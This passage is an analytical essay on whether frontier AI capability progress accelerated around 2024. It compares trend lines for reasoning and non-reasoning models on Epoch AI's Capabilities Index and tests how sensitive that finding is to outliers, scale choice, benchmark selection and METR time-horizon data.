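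By August 2025, reasoning models had set six records, and the slope of the line fitted to them had settled at 14.0 points a year. The quadratic was fitted to both the slow progress of 2023 and the fast progress of late 2024, so it predicted that progress would keep speeding up. Its slope was already about 21 points a year and was increasing by nearly 7 points a year each year, and its predictions for the next four records were all too high. The separate line for reasoning models had the advantage of leaving out the older models.

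Averaged over the two cutoffs, the quadratic and the separate line both miss by about 3 points, and the single line misses by more than 6. This illustration uses only three of the eight curves and two cutoffs, but it matches the pattern in Epoch's results. A line that assumes constant progress since 2022 predicts badly, while a jump followed by a steeper line is hard to tell apart, on average, from a gradual acceleration.

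Epoch's way of deciding which curves count as close to the best is also approximate. Epoch removed one model at a time and compared the curves' errors again (for daily versions of the data, it removed blocks of 10%). A curve counted as one of the best performers if it beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these trials. Epoch presents this as a check on stability, not a formal statistical test.

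The validation contains less independent evidence than the number of forecasts suggests. Fewer than four non-overlapping six-month periods fit between June 2024 and April 2026, so many of the forecasts target the same few models. The predictions never use later scores, but the choice of curves involved hindsight, because when Epoch drew up its list, it knew that reasoning models had done well. A forecaster in June 2024 would have had little reason to prepare a separate line for a kind of model that OpenAI had not yet released.

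Still, these results make a single straight line much harder to defend than the AIC comparison did. They also suggest why the earlier tests found a breakpoint several months before the first reasoning models. Those tests used joined lines, which can't jump, so if the record jumped in September 2024, the lines could only fit it by starting the steeper slope earlier.

### Fourteen points a year against six

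In September 2026, Epoch AI updated the two lines. The line for reasoning models is the one with 13 records, and it rises by 14.2 points a year. The line for non-reasoning models runs through ten models, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025, each of which scored higher than all earlier non-reasoning models. It rises by 6.4 points a year, so the reasoning line is 2.2 times as steep.

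On o1-mini's release date, the reasoning line is at 137.3 and the other line is at 132.6. This 4.7-point jump equals about nine months of progress at the older pace.

Epoch classed every model up to and including GPT-4.5 as non-reasoning, apart from seven named exceptions such as o1 and DeepSeek-R1, and every later model as reasoning. The update did not rerun the comparison of eight curves. It assumed this split and measured each group's slope, so "14 against 6" describes the two groups and is not a fourth test for a speed-up. The update does add several more months of records for reasoning models. Those records stayed close to a straight line, which counts against curves that keep getting steeper.

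The non-reasoning line is a much poorer fit:

| Model | Release | ECI | Line | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 14 Mar 2023 | 126.2 | 123.0 | +3.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 29 Feb 2024 | 126.5 | 129.2 | −2.7 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 9 Apr 2024 | 127.6 | 129.9 | −2.3 |
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | 128.8 | 130.5 | −1.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20 Jun 2024 | 130.0 | 131.1 | −1.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 24 Sep 2024 | 132.7 | 132.8 | −0.1 |
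| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new version) | 22 Oct 2024 | 134.3 | 133.3 | +1.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 11 Dec 2024 | 135.2 | 134.2 | +1.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash (new version) | 5 Feb 2025 | 135.8 | 135.2 | +0.6 |
| GPT-4.5 | 27 Feb 2025 | 137.6 | 135.5 | +2.1 |

The standard formula gives a 90% interval of about 4.2 to 8.6 points a year for this slope, well below the 13.1 to 15.3 for reasoning models. The formula assumes a straight trend, but the gaps in the last column show a clear bend. GPT-4 is far above the line, the next five models are below it, and the last four are above it. The best non-reasoning score rose by 0.3 points in the year after GPT-4 and by 11.1 points in the year after Claude 3 Opus.

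The slope of 6.4 therefore depends heavily on GPT-4, whose score is uncertain (90% interval 120.8 to 130.1). If its true score were 123, the slope would be 7.8. Without GPT-4, the other nine models rise by 10.8 points a year, and the slope ratio drops from 2.2 to 1.3. Starting from GPT-4 lowers the slope because that model was unusually far ahead of its time, while starting from Claude 3 Opus raises it because that model came at the end of a long standstill. But non-reasoning models also improved during 2024, so comparing 14 points a year with 6 hides the part of the speed-up that was already under way before o1-mini.

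## Does the speed-up depend on which models are counted?

The size of the speed-up depends heavily on which models are counted. At the overall frontier, the slope ratio ranges from about 1.3 to 2.8, depending mainly on how analysts treat GPT-4 and how they weight the days between releases. Among a single company's models, it ranges from 0.9 to 3.2. The one-off jump in ability that came with the first reasoning models is less sensitive to these choices.

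### Four ways to prepare the data

Epoch AI ran its April 2026 comparison of eight curves on four versions of the data:

- **Record-setting models:** one point per record, the usual choice.
- **Named releases:** the main numbered models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, without minor variants, whether or not they set a record.
- **Daily maximum:** one point per day, with the current record carried forward until a model beats it.
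- **Daily interpolation:** one point per day again, but on straight lines drawn from each record to the next.

A list of record-setting models includes only those that scored higher than every earlier model, and it has more points from periods when new records were frequent. GPT-4 held the record for a year and contributes one point, while the first four months of 2026 contribute three. A list of named releases includes models whether or not they set a record, so it doesn't favour models with luckily high scores, but someone has to decide which models are minor variants.

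The daily maximum gives each day equal weight, but it has a bias of its own. Suppose developers' best internal systems improve steadily by 10 points a year. If a new model comes out once a year, the public record trails the internal one by 5 points on average. If one comes out every seven weeks, it trails by less than 1 point. A switch from the first rhythm to the second therefore adds more than 4 points to the public record with no change in the underlying pace. Epoch AI introduced interpolation to avoid this effect. (An interpolated value depends on the next record, so nobody could have known it on the day itself.)

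Three of these methods are mechanical enough to apply directly to the September 2026 scores, with the frontier split into non-reasoning and reasoning models:

| Preparation | Non-reasoning, points a year | Reasoning, points a year | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| One point per record | 6.4 | 14.2 | 2.2 |
| Daily maximum | 5.2 | 14.7 | 2.8 |
| Daily interpolation | 5.7 | 13.9 | 2.4 |

Epoch AI reports that its broad conclusions held in all four versions, and these figures are consistent with that. Weighting by days makes the contrast larger, because GPT-4's year at the top takes up about half of the non-reasoning period. The daily versions remove the bias from uneven releases, but the result still depends just as much on that one year.

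Epoch's leave-one-out check removed one model at a time and tested only which curve forecast best. The check is sensitive to individual models because, with fewer than 20 records, a single removal that changes which curve forecasts best is enough to reach its 5% threshold. But separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models could still forecast best even if the ratio of their slopes changed a great deal.

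### How much GPT-4 pulls on the line

Removing GPT-4 from Epoch AI's September table lowers the ratio from 2.2 to 1.3, because the non-reasoning slope rises from 6.4 to 10.8 points a year.

GPT-4 has this effect because of its date. The pull of a point on a fitted line is its leverage:

h = 1/n + (t − t̄)² / Σ(tⱼ − t̄)²

Here n is the number of points, t is the model's release date, t̄ is the average date, and the sum runs over all n points. GPT-4 came out 483 days before the average date of the ten non-reasoning record-setters, while the next-earliest model, Claude 3 Opus, came out only 131 days before that date. GPT-4's squared distance makes up 58% of the sum, which gives it a leverage of 0.68. The average leverage for ten points is 0.20, and none of the other nine exceeds 0.24.

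A leverage of 0.68 means that raising GPT-4's score by one point would raise the line at its date by 0.68 points. It would also lower the slope by about 0.4 points a year. Removing any one of the other nine models leaves the slope between 5.8 and 6.4. For the reasoning line, removing any single model leaves the slope between 13.8 and 14.6.

The nine remaining models all lie within a point of the line fitted to them. Extended back to March 2023, that line gives 116.2, but GPT-4 scored 126.2. GPT-4 was therefore about eleven months ahead of the trend that later models followed.

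Even the slope of 10.8 is lower than the slope for reasoning models. Its 90% interval from the textbook formula is 9.9 to 11.6, compared with 13.1 to 15.3 for reasoning models. The formula uses only the scatter around the line, so it leaves out any error that the early scores share. The jump also remains. On 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-mini, the reasoning line is 4.9 points above the nine-model line, or 4.7 points if GPT-4 is included.

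Deleting a record from the list is a crude test, however, because other models would have held the record instead. The table includes a second version of GPT-4, from June 2023, with a score of 121.9. Without the March version, the June version would have led until a GPT-4 Turbo model dated January 2024 scored 126.0. A line through these two and the nine later models rises by 9.5 points a year, which gives a slope ratio of 1.5.

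The two versions of GPT-4, released only three months apart, also differ by 4.3 points. Their 90% intervals (120.8 to 130.1 for March and 116.0 to 124.2 for June) overlap. The March score may be too high, or the June version may really have been weaker on these benchmarks. Either way, the model with the most influence on the non-reasoning slope has one of the less certain scores.

A good argument for keeping GPT-4 is that its lead was real, so removing it discards the best evidence about the pace of progress in 2023. GPT-4 led the index for roughly a year, longer than any model since, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). About 50 other models in the September table came out before Claude 3 Opus took the record, and none scored higher than GPT-4. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* calls GPT-4 "a genuine outlier at launch".

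A genuine outlier can still be a poor starting point for a trend line, because the line leaves out the large advance that produced the outlier and includes the slow period that followed. The slope of 6.4 describes only how fast the record rose after GPT-4. Estimating how fast it rose before reasoning models in general requires data from before March 2023.

### Adding models from 2021 and 2022

Epoch AI's earlier breakpoint analysis does include older models, back to December 2021. It starts there because only two models from 2019 and 2020 had enough scores. Its slope before the breakpoint is 8.3 points a year, which is between the 6.4 and 10.8 of the shorter series.

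GPT-4 has much less influence on the longer series because it is no longer at one end. A line fitted separately to the six records from Gopher to Claude 3 Opus rises by 9.0 points a year, or 8.1 without GPT-4.

But the result now depends on the earliest models. The first three records, Gopher, GLaM and Megatron-Turing NLG, came within eight weeks of one another. GLaM came out five days after Gopher and scored five points more, a jump that reflects when two companies published more than how fast models were improving. Without these three, the line starts with GPT-3.5 in March 2022 and rises by only 4.1 points a year, which would make the speed-up look much larger.

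These early scores are also very uncertain. When Ho and colleagues added similarly sparse early data to their fit, the slope of their single line for the whole period fell from 0.55 to 0.42 units a year (from about 13 ECI points to 10). The extra years support a pace of about 8 points a year before 2024, but they aren't enough to establish it.

### Why record scores run high

Record scores tend to be overestimates, and more so when more models compete. Suppose two models have the same true ability and their errors are independent, with a standard deviation of s. The higher of the two estimates will be about 0.56s too high on average. With five such models, the highest will be about 1.16s too high, and with ten, about 1.54s. This follows from picking the maximum, even if no developer cheats.

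OpenAI released its first two reasoning models, o1-mini and o1-preview, on the same day. Epoch AI scores o1-mini at 136.6 (90% interval 133.0 to 138.0) and o1-preview at 135.8 (132.2 to 139.3), so o1-mini's interval lies entirely within o1-preview's. Only o1-mini is on the list, because its score is higher. Replacing it with o1-preview would raise the reasoning slope from 14.2 to 14.4.

A constant overestimate would raise the whole line without changing its slope. The slope changes only if the overestimate grows or shrinks over time, and more frequent releases could make it grow. The Decoder reports that the lead has changed hands 17 times since GPT-4 lost it, and that the median leader stayed on top for about seven weeks. More models now compete closely for each record, so the winner is more likely to rank first because random error raised its score.

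A rough calculation suggests that overestimated record scores explain only a small part of the slope. The intervals for recent records imply a standard deviation of about 1.5 points. If the number of equally able contenders had grown from one to five since September 2024, the expected overestimate would have risen by about 1.7 points. Over the 21 months of records set by reasoning models, that would account for 1 point a year of the 14.2-point annual slope. The true effect is probably smaller, because models share benchmarks and many of their errors are correlated.

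The early records may have the opposite problem. Fewer models competed for them, but their scores have larger errors, with an interval nearly seven points wide for Claude 3 Opus and more than nine for GPT-4. If GPT-4's score is too high, the trend line starting there is too flat, which could account for part of the slow pace after GPT-4.

Ho and colleagues also selected among each model's scores, using the highest when they had results from several evaluation settings. Reasoning models often come with several effort settings, which gives evaluators more scores to choose from. Much of the advantage this gives reasoning models is real, because a model that works longer on a problem often solves more, but some of it may be luck.

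### Which models count as reasoning models?

Because Epoch AI sorts models mostly by date, its reasoning group includes some that don't write out long chains of reasoning, such as OpenAI's GPT-4.1. These misclassifications don't affect the reasoning line. GPT-4.1 scored 137.5 in April 2025, when the record was already 144.6, and no later non-reasoning model set a record.

Omitted models do matter for the non-reasoning line, which ends with GPT-4.5 in February 2025 even though developers kept releasing non-reasoning models. Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July 2025 and a separate reasoning version, Kimi K2 Thinking, in November. Kimi K2 scored 140.6, three points above GPT-4.5. For Kimi K2's release date, the ten-model line gives 137.9 and the steeper line, which leaves out GPT-4, gives 141.3. On this evidence, the steeper line describes non-reasoning models better.

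However, Kimi K2 came out ten months after the first reasoning models and may have benefited from them. Developers can train one model on another's outputs, which is called distillation, and they often don't say whether they have. Ho and colleagues therefore had to guess which models in their data were distilled. They point out that reasoning models could also benefit from non-reasoning ones, since OpenAI may have partly distilled the reasoning model o3 from GPT-4.5.

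The same doubt applies to half of the non-reasoning records, because five of the ten came out after o1-mini and o1-preview. If late non-reasoning models learned from reasoning models, 6.4 points a year overstates the pace before reasoning models. The first five records rise by 2.3 points a year, so removing the late models would raise the speed-up from twofold to sixfold. That increase is again due to GPT-4, since the other four early records rise by 11.5 points a year without it.

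The late models' scores show little sign of outside help. Scores for the five models released between September 2024 and February 2025 rise by 9.5 points a year, slightly less than for the four from spring 2024. The best non-reasoning score also did not jump when reasoning models appeared. It rose from 130.0 in June 2024 to 132.7 in late September, a rate of about 10 points a year. Each period covers only a few months, so these comparisons could miss a modest benefit.

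Some models would be hard to classify even with a perfect record of how each was trained. Epoch AI cautions that the split is "not a perfectly clean dichotomy", because developers changed several parts of their training and use of models over the same few months. The split therefore also partly separates earlier models from later ones.

### One developer at a time

The overall record mixes companies that started competing at different times. When each company gets its own record list, using Epoch AI's September scores and Epoch AI's split, the lists differ widely. In the table, the jump is the gap between a group's two lines on the day it released its first reasoning model.

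| Models counted | Non-reasoning, points a year | Reasoning, points a year | Slope ratio | Jump, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 4.4 | 14.1 | 3.2 | 6.5 |
| Anthropic | 11.1 | 15.5 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| Google | 13.8 | 12.4 | 0.9 | 4.3 |
| Open-weight models | 12.4 | 10.4 | 0.8 | 5.6 |

(Open-weight models are those whose trained parameters anyone can download. Each line rests on between five and thirteen records.)

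OpenAI's models sped up by far the most. The company's non-reasoning line starts with GPT-4 and includes a long period of small gains, from 126.2 in March 2023 to 129.4 in November 2024. Google's line starts with PaLM 2 at 114.7, more than 11 points behind GPT-4. Google and open-weight developers have steep early slopes partly because they were catching up with an existing model, which is usually easier than setting a record.

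OpenAI's slope before reasoning models is low because its series began with an exceptional model, and the followers' slopes are high because they were catching up. Neither is therefore a reliable measure of the pace in that period. Anthropic is between the two, and its ratio of 1.4 is close to the 1.3 for the overall frontier without GPT-4.

All four rows show a jump, although Anthropic's is too small to mean much with so few records. The jump is clearest among open-weight models. The Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3, a non-reasoning model that scored 133.1, in December 2024. Its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 followed 25 days later and scored 139.7. At the earlier pace, open-weight models would have needed about six months to gain as much.

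The lower slope of open-weight models since then is consistent with a separate comparison. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, found that open models' average lag behind the best closed models had grown from three months in an October 2025 analysis to four months since January 2026. Open-weight models have improved quickly, but more slowly than the frontier.

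Anthropic also fits lines to its own models on its internal index, the AECI. A reader commenting on the essay *Over eight months of progress in two* quotes Anthropic as giving a slope of about 13.6 AECI points a year for eight record-setting models up to Claude Opus 4.6. This is close to Epoch's 14.2, but the two indices use different units. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the AECI relies on hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks that overlap little with the public data.

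Counting every model, whatever its score, gives yet another answer. In Epoch AI's September table, the median score was 104.4 for models from 2023, 122.5 for those from 2024 and 142.1 for those from 2025. The median rose 18 points in the first year and 20 in the second, with no sign of a doubling. For models from the first eight months of 2026, the median was 152.1.

The median is a poor measure of the frontier because it depends on which weaker models evaluators chose to test. The 2023 list includes many small open models, such as LLaMA-7B and Dolly 2.0-12b, and later lists have far fewer. As evaluators stopped testing the weakest models, the median rose faster than the models improved. This effect was probably strongest in the early years, so it could hide a real speed-up among typical models.

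## Could the scale or the choice of benchmarks have produced the speed-up?

An uneven scale or a changing set of benchmarks could have exaggerated the speed-up, but neither is likely to explain all of it. Every comparison so far has treated a gain from 110 to 120 ECI points as equal to one from 140 to 150. The comparisons also haven't accounted for the choice of benchmarks, even though people write new ones with the latest models in mind.

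### Why the size of a point matters

Progress sped up if the gain in a later year was larger than the gain in an earlier one. Checking this requires the distances between models on the scale, not just their order. For example, knowing that GPT-5 is better than o3 and that o3 is better than o1 isn't enough to work out which of the two gaps is larger.

*Position* (2025) stresses that ability in item response theory depends on the chosen statistical model. The ECI turns benchmark scores into distances in ability by assuming a logistic S-curve. Under this assumption, a rise from 50% to 73% on any one benchmark is the same gain in ability as a rise from 73% to 88%, or from 88% to 95%, and a rise from 85% to 95% is three times as large a gain as one from 50% to 60%.

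A different scale can therefore fit the same scores equally well. Any transformation that preserves the order of the abilities gives an equally valid model, a point that *Artificiality's First Exam* (Hernández-Orallo, 2026) traces to work from 1975. In the example below, scale B matches scale A up to 130, and each point above 130 on scale A counts as two on scale B.

| Year | Ability, scale A | Ability, scale B | Expected score on one benchmark |
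|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 110 | 110 | 12% |
| 1 | 120 | 120 | 27% |
| 2 | 130 | 130 | 50% |
| 3 | 140 | 150 | 73% |
| 4 | 150 | 170 | 88% |

Ability rises by a steady 10 points a year on scale A, while on scale B the pace doubles after year 2. Both scales predict the same scores because the benchmark's curve rises half as steeply above 130 on scale B, so no benchmark result could show which scale is right.

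The same kind of rescaling can remove the observed speed-up. The record score was about 127 points in April 2024, where Epoch AI places the breakpoint. If every point above 127 counted as 0.54 of a point, the later slope of 15.5 points a year would fall to the earlier 8.3, and GPT-5 would score about 139 instead of 150.

### How plausible is a scale without the speed-up?

A scale that removes the speed-up would need rather odd benchmark curves. Every curve would have to become almost twice as steep at an ability of 127 points, even though that ability corresponds to a score of about 19% on WeirdML and about 2% on ARC-AGI. The ECI needs only one curve shape for all benchmarks, which is a reason to prefer its scale but doesn't prove that its points are equal steps in ability.

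ECI points also have a definite meaning in terms of scores, because each extra point multiplies the odds of success on a given benchmark (the share of correct answers divided by the share of wrong ones) by a constant factor. On ARC-AGI, a slope of 8.3 points a year multiplies the odds by about 6 each year, and a slope of 15.5 multiplies them by about 26. The speed-up is therefore a substantive claim about test results. Benchmark data cannot show whether equal steps in the odds are also equal steps in intelligence.

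Ho and colleagues also tried a clipped line in place of the logistic curve as the shape shared by all benchmarks. The expected score rises with capability in a straight line from 0% to 100% and is flat outside that range, so on any one benchmark, a 10-point rise corresponds to the same gain in capability wherever it falls between 0% and 100%.

Ho and colleagues compared the two shapes by cross-validation, fitting each to nine-tenths of the scores and predicting the rest, ten times over. The mean squared error was 0.0098 for the S-curve and 0.0095 for the clipped line, so both typically missed by just under 10 percentage points. The S-curve had a slightly better AIC. The two shapes are very different, but the data don't show which is better. Ho and colleagues don't report a slope ratio for the clipped line, so their test doesn't show whether the speed-up would remain if the clipped line replaced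 the S-curve.

Using the wrong curve to relate capability to score on every benchmark probably would not have produced the speed-up. It would distort short distances on the capability scale, but the same error would repeat on each benchmark and roughly even out over longer distances, as it would if you measured a room with identical, unevenly marked rulers laid end to end. Frontier models passed through the range of several benchmarks both before and after 2024, so the error should mostly add ripples to the trend.

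It would be a more serious problem if the curve relating ability to score had a different shape for old and new benchmarks, because they would then measure ability in units of different sizes. Critics of the index doubt that chess puzzles, science questions and long programming tasks all relate to general ability through the same curve. If they don't, and the newer benchmarks differ systematically from the older ones, the error accumulates along the chain of linked benchmarks and can bend the trend.

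The lower part of the ECI scale can shift when the index is revised. Between Epoch AI's two editions, the gap between LLaMA-7B and GPT-4 shrank by 12%, from 34.4 points to 30.2. The distance from 130 to 150 could not shrink, because the scale is anchored at those two scores. If the gaps between the early record-setters shrank by the same 12%, the slope before the breakpoint would fall from 8.3 to 7.3 points a year and the slope ratio would rise from 1.85 to about 2.1. Errors in the scale could therefore understate a speed-up as well as exaggerate it.

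### Benchmarks written for the models they test

Researchers usually write a new benchmark when current models have nearly mastered the old ones, and they choose tasks that separate those models. Greater difficulty alone doesn't bias the index, because the index estimates each benchmark's difficulty. Higher discrimination doesn't bias it either, as long as it is estimated correctly. The choice of benchmarks could therefore have produced the speed-up only if something more specific went wrong, such as an error in these estimates.

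One way the fit could produce a false speed-up is by underestimating how sharply the newer benchmarks discriminate between models. Suppose the best score on a benchmark rises from 27% to 73% in a year. If the benchmark's true discrimination is 0.16, the gain is 12.5 ECI points, but a fit that estimates the discrimination at 0.12 would give 16.7 points.

One critic calculates that benchmarks released since 2024 have, on average, about 1.5 times the discrimination of older ones. The original fit penalized large parameter values, and without that penalty the critic gets a ratio of about 2. If the estimates without the penalty are right, the original fit could have stretched the distances between recent models by up to a third. Correcting a stretch of a third would cut the slope ratio from 1.85 to about 1.4. But without the penalty, sparse data can make discrimination estimates much too high.

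A second possible explanation is that the skills the benchmarks test have changed. Many benchmarks released from 2024 onwards involve mathematics, programming or long chains of steps, which are the strengths of reasoning models. The single ability score may have gradually become more a measure of reasoning ability.

The size of the speed-up could depend on how much weight an index gives to reasoning. Suppose an index is a weighted average of reasoning and all other skills, and both improve by 8 points a year until 2024. Reasoning then speeds up to 16 points a year while the rest stays at 8. The index speeds up by a factor of 1.25 if reasoning has a quarter of the weight, and by a factor of 1.75 if it has three quarters.

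A change in the weights has much less effect if no skill has sped up. Suppose new models are 10 points better at reasoning than at other skills, and reasoning and the other skills all keep improving by 8 points a year. Raising the weight on reasoning from a quarter to three quarters adds 5 points to the index once, after which the index goes back to rising by 8 points a year. A shift in the benchmarks could therefore produce a jump like the one of nearly 5 points that came with the first reasoning models. It is a poor explanation for a slope that has stayed steep for almost two years, unless progress on the tested skills did speed up.

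Training towards the tests could also raise scores without a matching gain in ability. To check for this, Ho and colleagues split benchmarks into those on which at least one large developer had published its own result and those on which none had. They used only benchmarks from 2024 or later, so that both groups would be about equally hard, and fitted abilities separately for each group. They included one benchmark in both groups to put the two fits on a common scale, and repeated the analysis with different choices of that benchmark.

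Models scored 0.12 units higher on the benchmarks that developers report, or about 3 ECI points. Random divisions of the benchmarks often produced gaps of similar size, with p-values from 0.10 to 0.37, so the difference is not statistically significant. With only 19 benchmarks, the test could easily have missed a modest effect.

The gap is too small to explain the speed-up, even if all 3 points came from training towards the tests. If that whole effect arose between the breakpoint in April 2024 and the last record in Epoch's analysis, in November 2025, it would account for about 1.8 points a year of the later slope of 15.5 points a year. Without it, the slope ratio would still be about 1.65. But the comparison would not show an advantage that extends to both groups of benchmarks, for example if training on competition mathematics also helps with mathematics benchmarks that no developer reports.

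Ho and colleagues made 100 refits, each with a random set of benchmarks left out. The median slope of a single line was 0.54 units a year, almost the same as with the full set, and the 95% range was 0.43 to 0.64, so the overall pace doesn't depend on a handful of benchmarks. But random removal can't reveal a bias that most of the benchmarks share, and the published result covers only the single slope, not the speed-up ratio.

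### The refits that would test the objection

In an online exchange about the ECI, a reader asked one of its critics what evidence would count against him and suggested three refits:

- Fit the index with several common curves in place of the logistic and see whether the speed-up survives.
- Score each model only on benchmarks that are older than the model.
- Let a benchmark's discrimination differ between models released before it and models released after it.

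The critic expected the speed-up to remain under a different curve and to shrink only slightly with older benchmarks, so he wouldn't treat either result as strong support for the ECI. His deeper complaint is that no statistical fit can establish equal steps in ability. If the speed-up disappeared, he would count that as strong evidence against the ECI. He also suggested using only benchmarks with similar discrimination, or having people rate how much multi-step reasoning each benchmark requires.

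His asymmetry seems too strict. If the speed-up still appeared on older benchmarks, that would be strong evidence against test-writers having created it by adapting their tests to the new models, even if it didn't settle whether equal steps on the scale represent equal gains in capability.

Neither Ho and colleagues nor Epoch AI has published a slope ratio from any of these refits. Restricting the data to older benchmarks has a practical drawback, because those benchmarks soon saturate. For example, a model at 162 points, about the level of Claude Fable 5, should score 97% on ARC-AGI.

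*The Price of Intelligence* (2026) estimates a separate ability scale in two stages to track the price of AI services at a given quality. The first stage fits only a set of anchor benchmarks that link older and newer models. The second stage adds the other benchmarks while keeping the anchors' values fixed, so a recent benchmark with few results can't distort the scale connecting older and newer models. The paper doesn't test for a speed-up, but a breakpoint test on such a scale would address part of the objection.

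### Three measures that sped up and one that did not

Another way to test the speed-up is to look for it on other measures. Epoch AI's comparison of eight curves used four measures, including the ECI.

| Measure | What it covers | End of first fitting window | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECI | Average scores on about 40 benchmarks | June 2024 | Yes |
| METR's 50% time horizon (logarithm) | About 230 software and research tasks | January 2024 | Yes |
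| Mathematics index | Individual questions from several benchmarks | September 2024 | Yes |
| WeirdML V2 index | Individual attempts at unusual machine-learning tasks | January 2025 | No |

The mathematics index combines questions from MATH Level 5, the OTIS Mock AIME and the FrontierMath tiers, and adds results from the site MathArena. Unlike the ECI, it does not rely on benchmark averages, but it still uses the logistic curve and joins older, easier tests to newer, harder ones.

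The WeirdML index comes from a single benchmark, so joining different tests cannot have caused a bend in its trend. A single straight line predicted its scores best. We would expect this if joining tests had created the speed-up seen in other indices, but there are at least two other explanations.

Epoch AI suggests that the format of WeirdML V2 may matter. A model gets five attempts to submit working code and cannot use external tools, and developers have not focused their recent reinforcement learning on that kind of setting. Progress on this benchmark may really have been steady while progress on other tasks sped up.

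The WeirdML data may also cover too short a period to show a change, since they include only about a year of models released before the first reasoning models. Without GPT-4, the ECI's early records cover a similarly short period, and its slope rises only modestly, from 10.8 to 14.2 points a year. OpenAI had already released o1-mini and o1 when the first WeirdML window closed in January 2025, so none of the forecasts covered the arrival of reasoning models, when a single line would have been most likely to fail.

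### How independent is METR's result?

METR's result is less open to the scale objection than the mathematics index is. Its unit is based on the time skilled people need for a task, so the logistic curve doesn't define the distances on its scale. Time also has a true zero, which makes a doubling meaningful without arbitrary anchors. As Ho and colleagues note, METR identified a possible change in 2024 from a doubling every seven months to one every four months, a speed-up by a factor of 1.75.

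The curve still affects the estimates, especially for the strongest models. Claude Opus 4.6 failed some very short tasks. In *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), METR changed the model's results to a success on every task under 15 minutes, and its estimated 50% time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The better results on easy tasks allowed a steeper curve, which reached 50% at a shorter task length.

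METR tried eleven alternatives to its usual fit, including curves with thicker tails and fits that assume no particular formula. Reasonable choices lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and generally affected older models less, so the usual curve may exaggerate recent growth. But the effect on the doubling time is modest. A horizon that doubles every four months doubles six times in two years. Cutting the last horizon by 35% removes 0.6 of a doubling and lengthens the doubling time to about 4.5 months, even if the earlier horizons don't change.

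Errors in the estimated task lengths could matter more. People's times vary widely, and some of the longest tasks have no successful human attempt, so METR relies on a researcher's estimate for those. The longest estimates are probably too high on average. METR can't rule out that correcting for this would reduce the horizons of the best models by 60%. With that reduction, the same calculation gives a doubling time of about 5.1 months, still shorter than seven months.

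METR considers the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than the curve. Claude Opus 4.6's horizon falls from just under 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes without the tasks that METR has made public, mostly because the model did so well on a few of them. When METR asked, Anthropic said it had not trained on these tasks.

METR's suite also combines separate sets of tasks. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* lists three: SWAA, a set of short computer tasks; HCAST, a broader set of harder software tasks; and RE-Bench, a small set of machine-learning research tasks. The same critic who questions the ECI points out that METR's trend steepens at about the point where models had mastered SWAA and further gains had to come from HCAST.

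Longer tasks could magnify small improvements. If a task takes 20 steps and every step must succeed, raising the success rate per step from 95% to 98% raises the success rate for the whole task from 36% to 67%. METR's formula gives each AI model its own steepness but doesn't give SWAA and HCAST separate discriminations, so it can't correct for a difference between the two sets. Steady progress could then look like a speed-up as models moved from SWAA's short tasks to HCAST's longer ones. This could plausibly explain some of the change, but the critic has not shown that the effect is large enough to explain a fall in doubling time from seven months to four.

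METR's result therefore does not independently confirm the ECI's, especially as the two cover many of the same models. Epoch AI cautions that all three measures that show a speed-up are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can easily check answers, so developers can use reinforcement learning. Progress may not have sped up as much on tasks that are harder to check.

METR does provide some separate evidence. It runs the tasks itself, so developers can't choose which results to publish, and about 85% of the tasks are private, which makes direct training on them much less likely. Both facts weaken the case that selective reporting or leaked questions produced the speed-up, but METR's evidence is still limited to software.

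Evidence from other fields mostly concerns the recent pace of progress. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated time horizons of 50 to 200 minutes for science questions, mathematics contests and software, with doubling times of two to six months, so METR's own suite is not an outlier. Establishing a speed-up across these fields would also require a comparable estimate of the earlier pace in each one.

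### Scales that do not depend on the models tested

A framework called ADeLe (Annotated-Demand-Levels) first uses a language model to rate how much each question demands on 18 dimensions, such as spatial reasoning or knowledge of a field. The ratings follow written descriptions of the levels from 0 to 5 and above. The framework's first version covers 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. A tested model's ability on a dimension is roughly the level at which it should succeed half the time on questions that are no more demanding in other respects. Unlike an ECI score, this ability score stays the same when evaluators add another model.

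An analysis of 21 models with ADeLe scores found nearly straight trends on almost all groups of dimensions and no sign of a change of pace. One of these dimensions, Volume, is roughly the logarithm of the time a competent person would need for a task, so it resembles METR's measure. On their face, these trends are evidence against a general speed-up.

This evidence is weak, however. The analysts fitted straight lines and judged the fit by eye, without testing for a breakpoint. The data contain no Claude models and no tasks that require tools. No question is rated above level 5, although the best models now exceed that level on every dimension. ADeLe also doesn't solve the problem of unequal steps. Most of its knowledge dimensions go from secondary school at level 3 to undergraduate study at level 4 and graduate study at level 5, and there is no reason to think these steps are equal.

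Hernández-Orallo proposes a scale with a natural unit, the bit. In his test, models continue sequences. A sequence's difficulty in bits is the information needed to describe the rule behind it, plus the logarithm of the number of computing steps needed to apply that rule. Each additional bit doubles the expected search for the answer, and zero means no search is needed. He estimates difficulty with a reference language model, so it doesn't depend on how well the tested models perform.

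The resulting abilities correlated with the ECI at 0.76 across the models tested. This supports the ECI's ordering of models more than the distances between them, since the test covers only twelve models and its bits still depend on the choice of reference model. None of the twelve predates the 2024 breakpoint, so the test can't yet show whether progress sped up on a scale measured in bits.

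## Were reasoning models the cause?

Reasoning models probably caused a jump of about five points in September 2024 and at least part of the steeper slope since then. They probably didn't cause the whole speed-up, because the best models without long reasoning were already improving quickly in the spring.

### A bend in April and a launch in September

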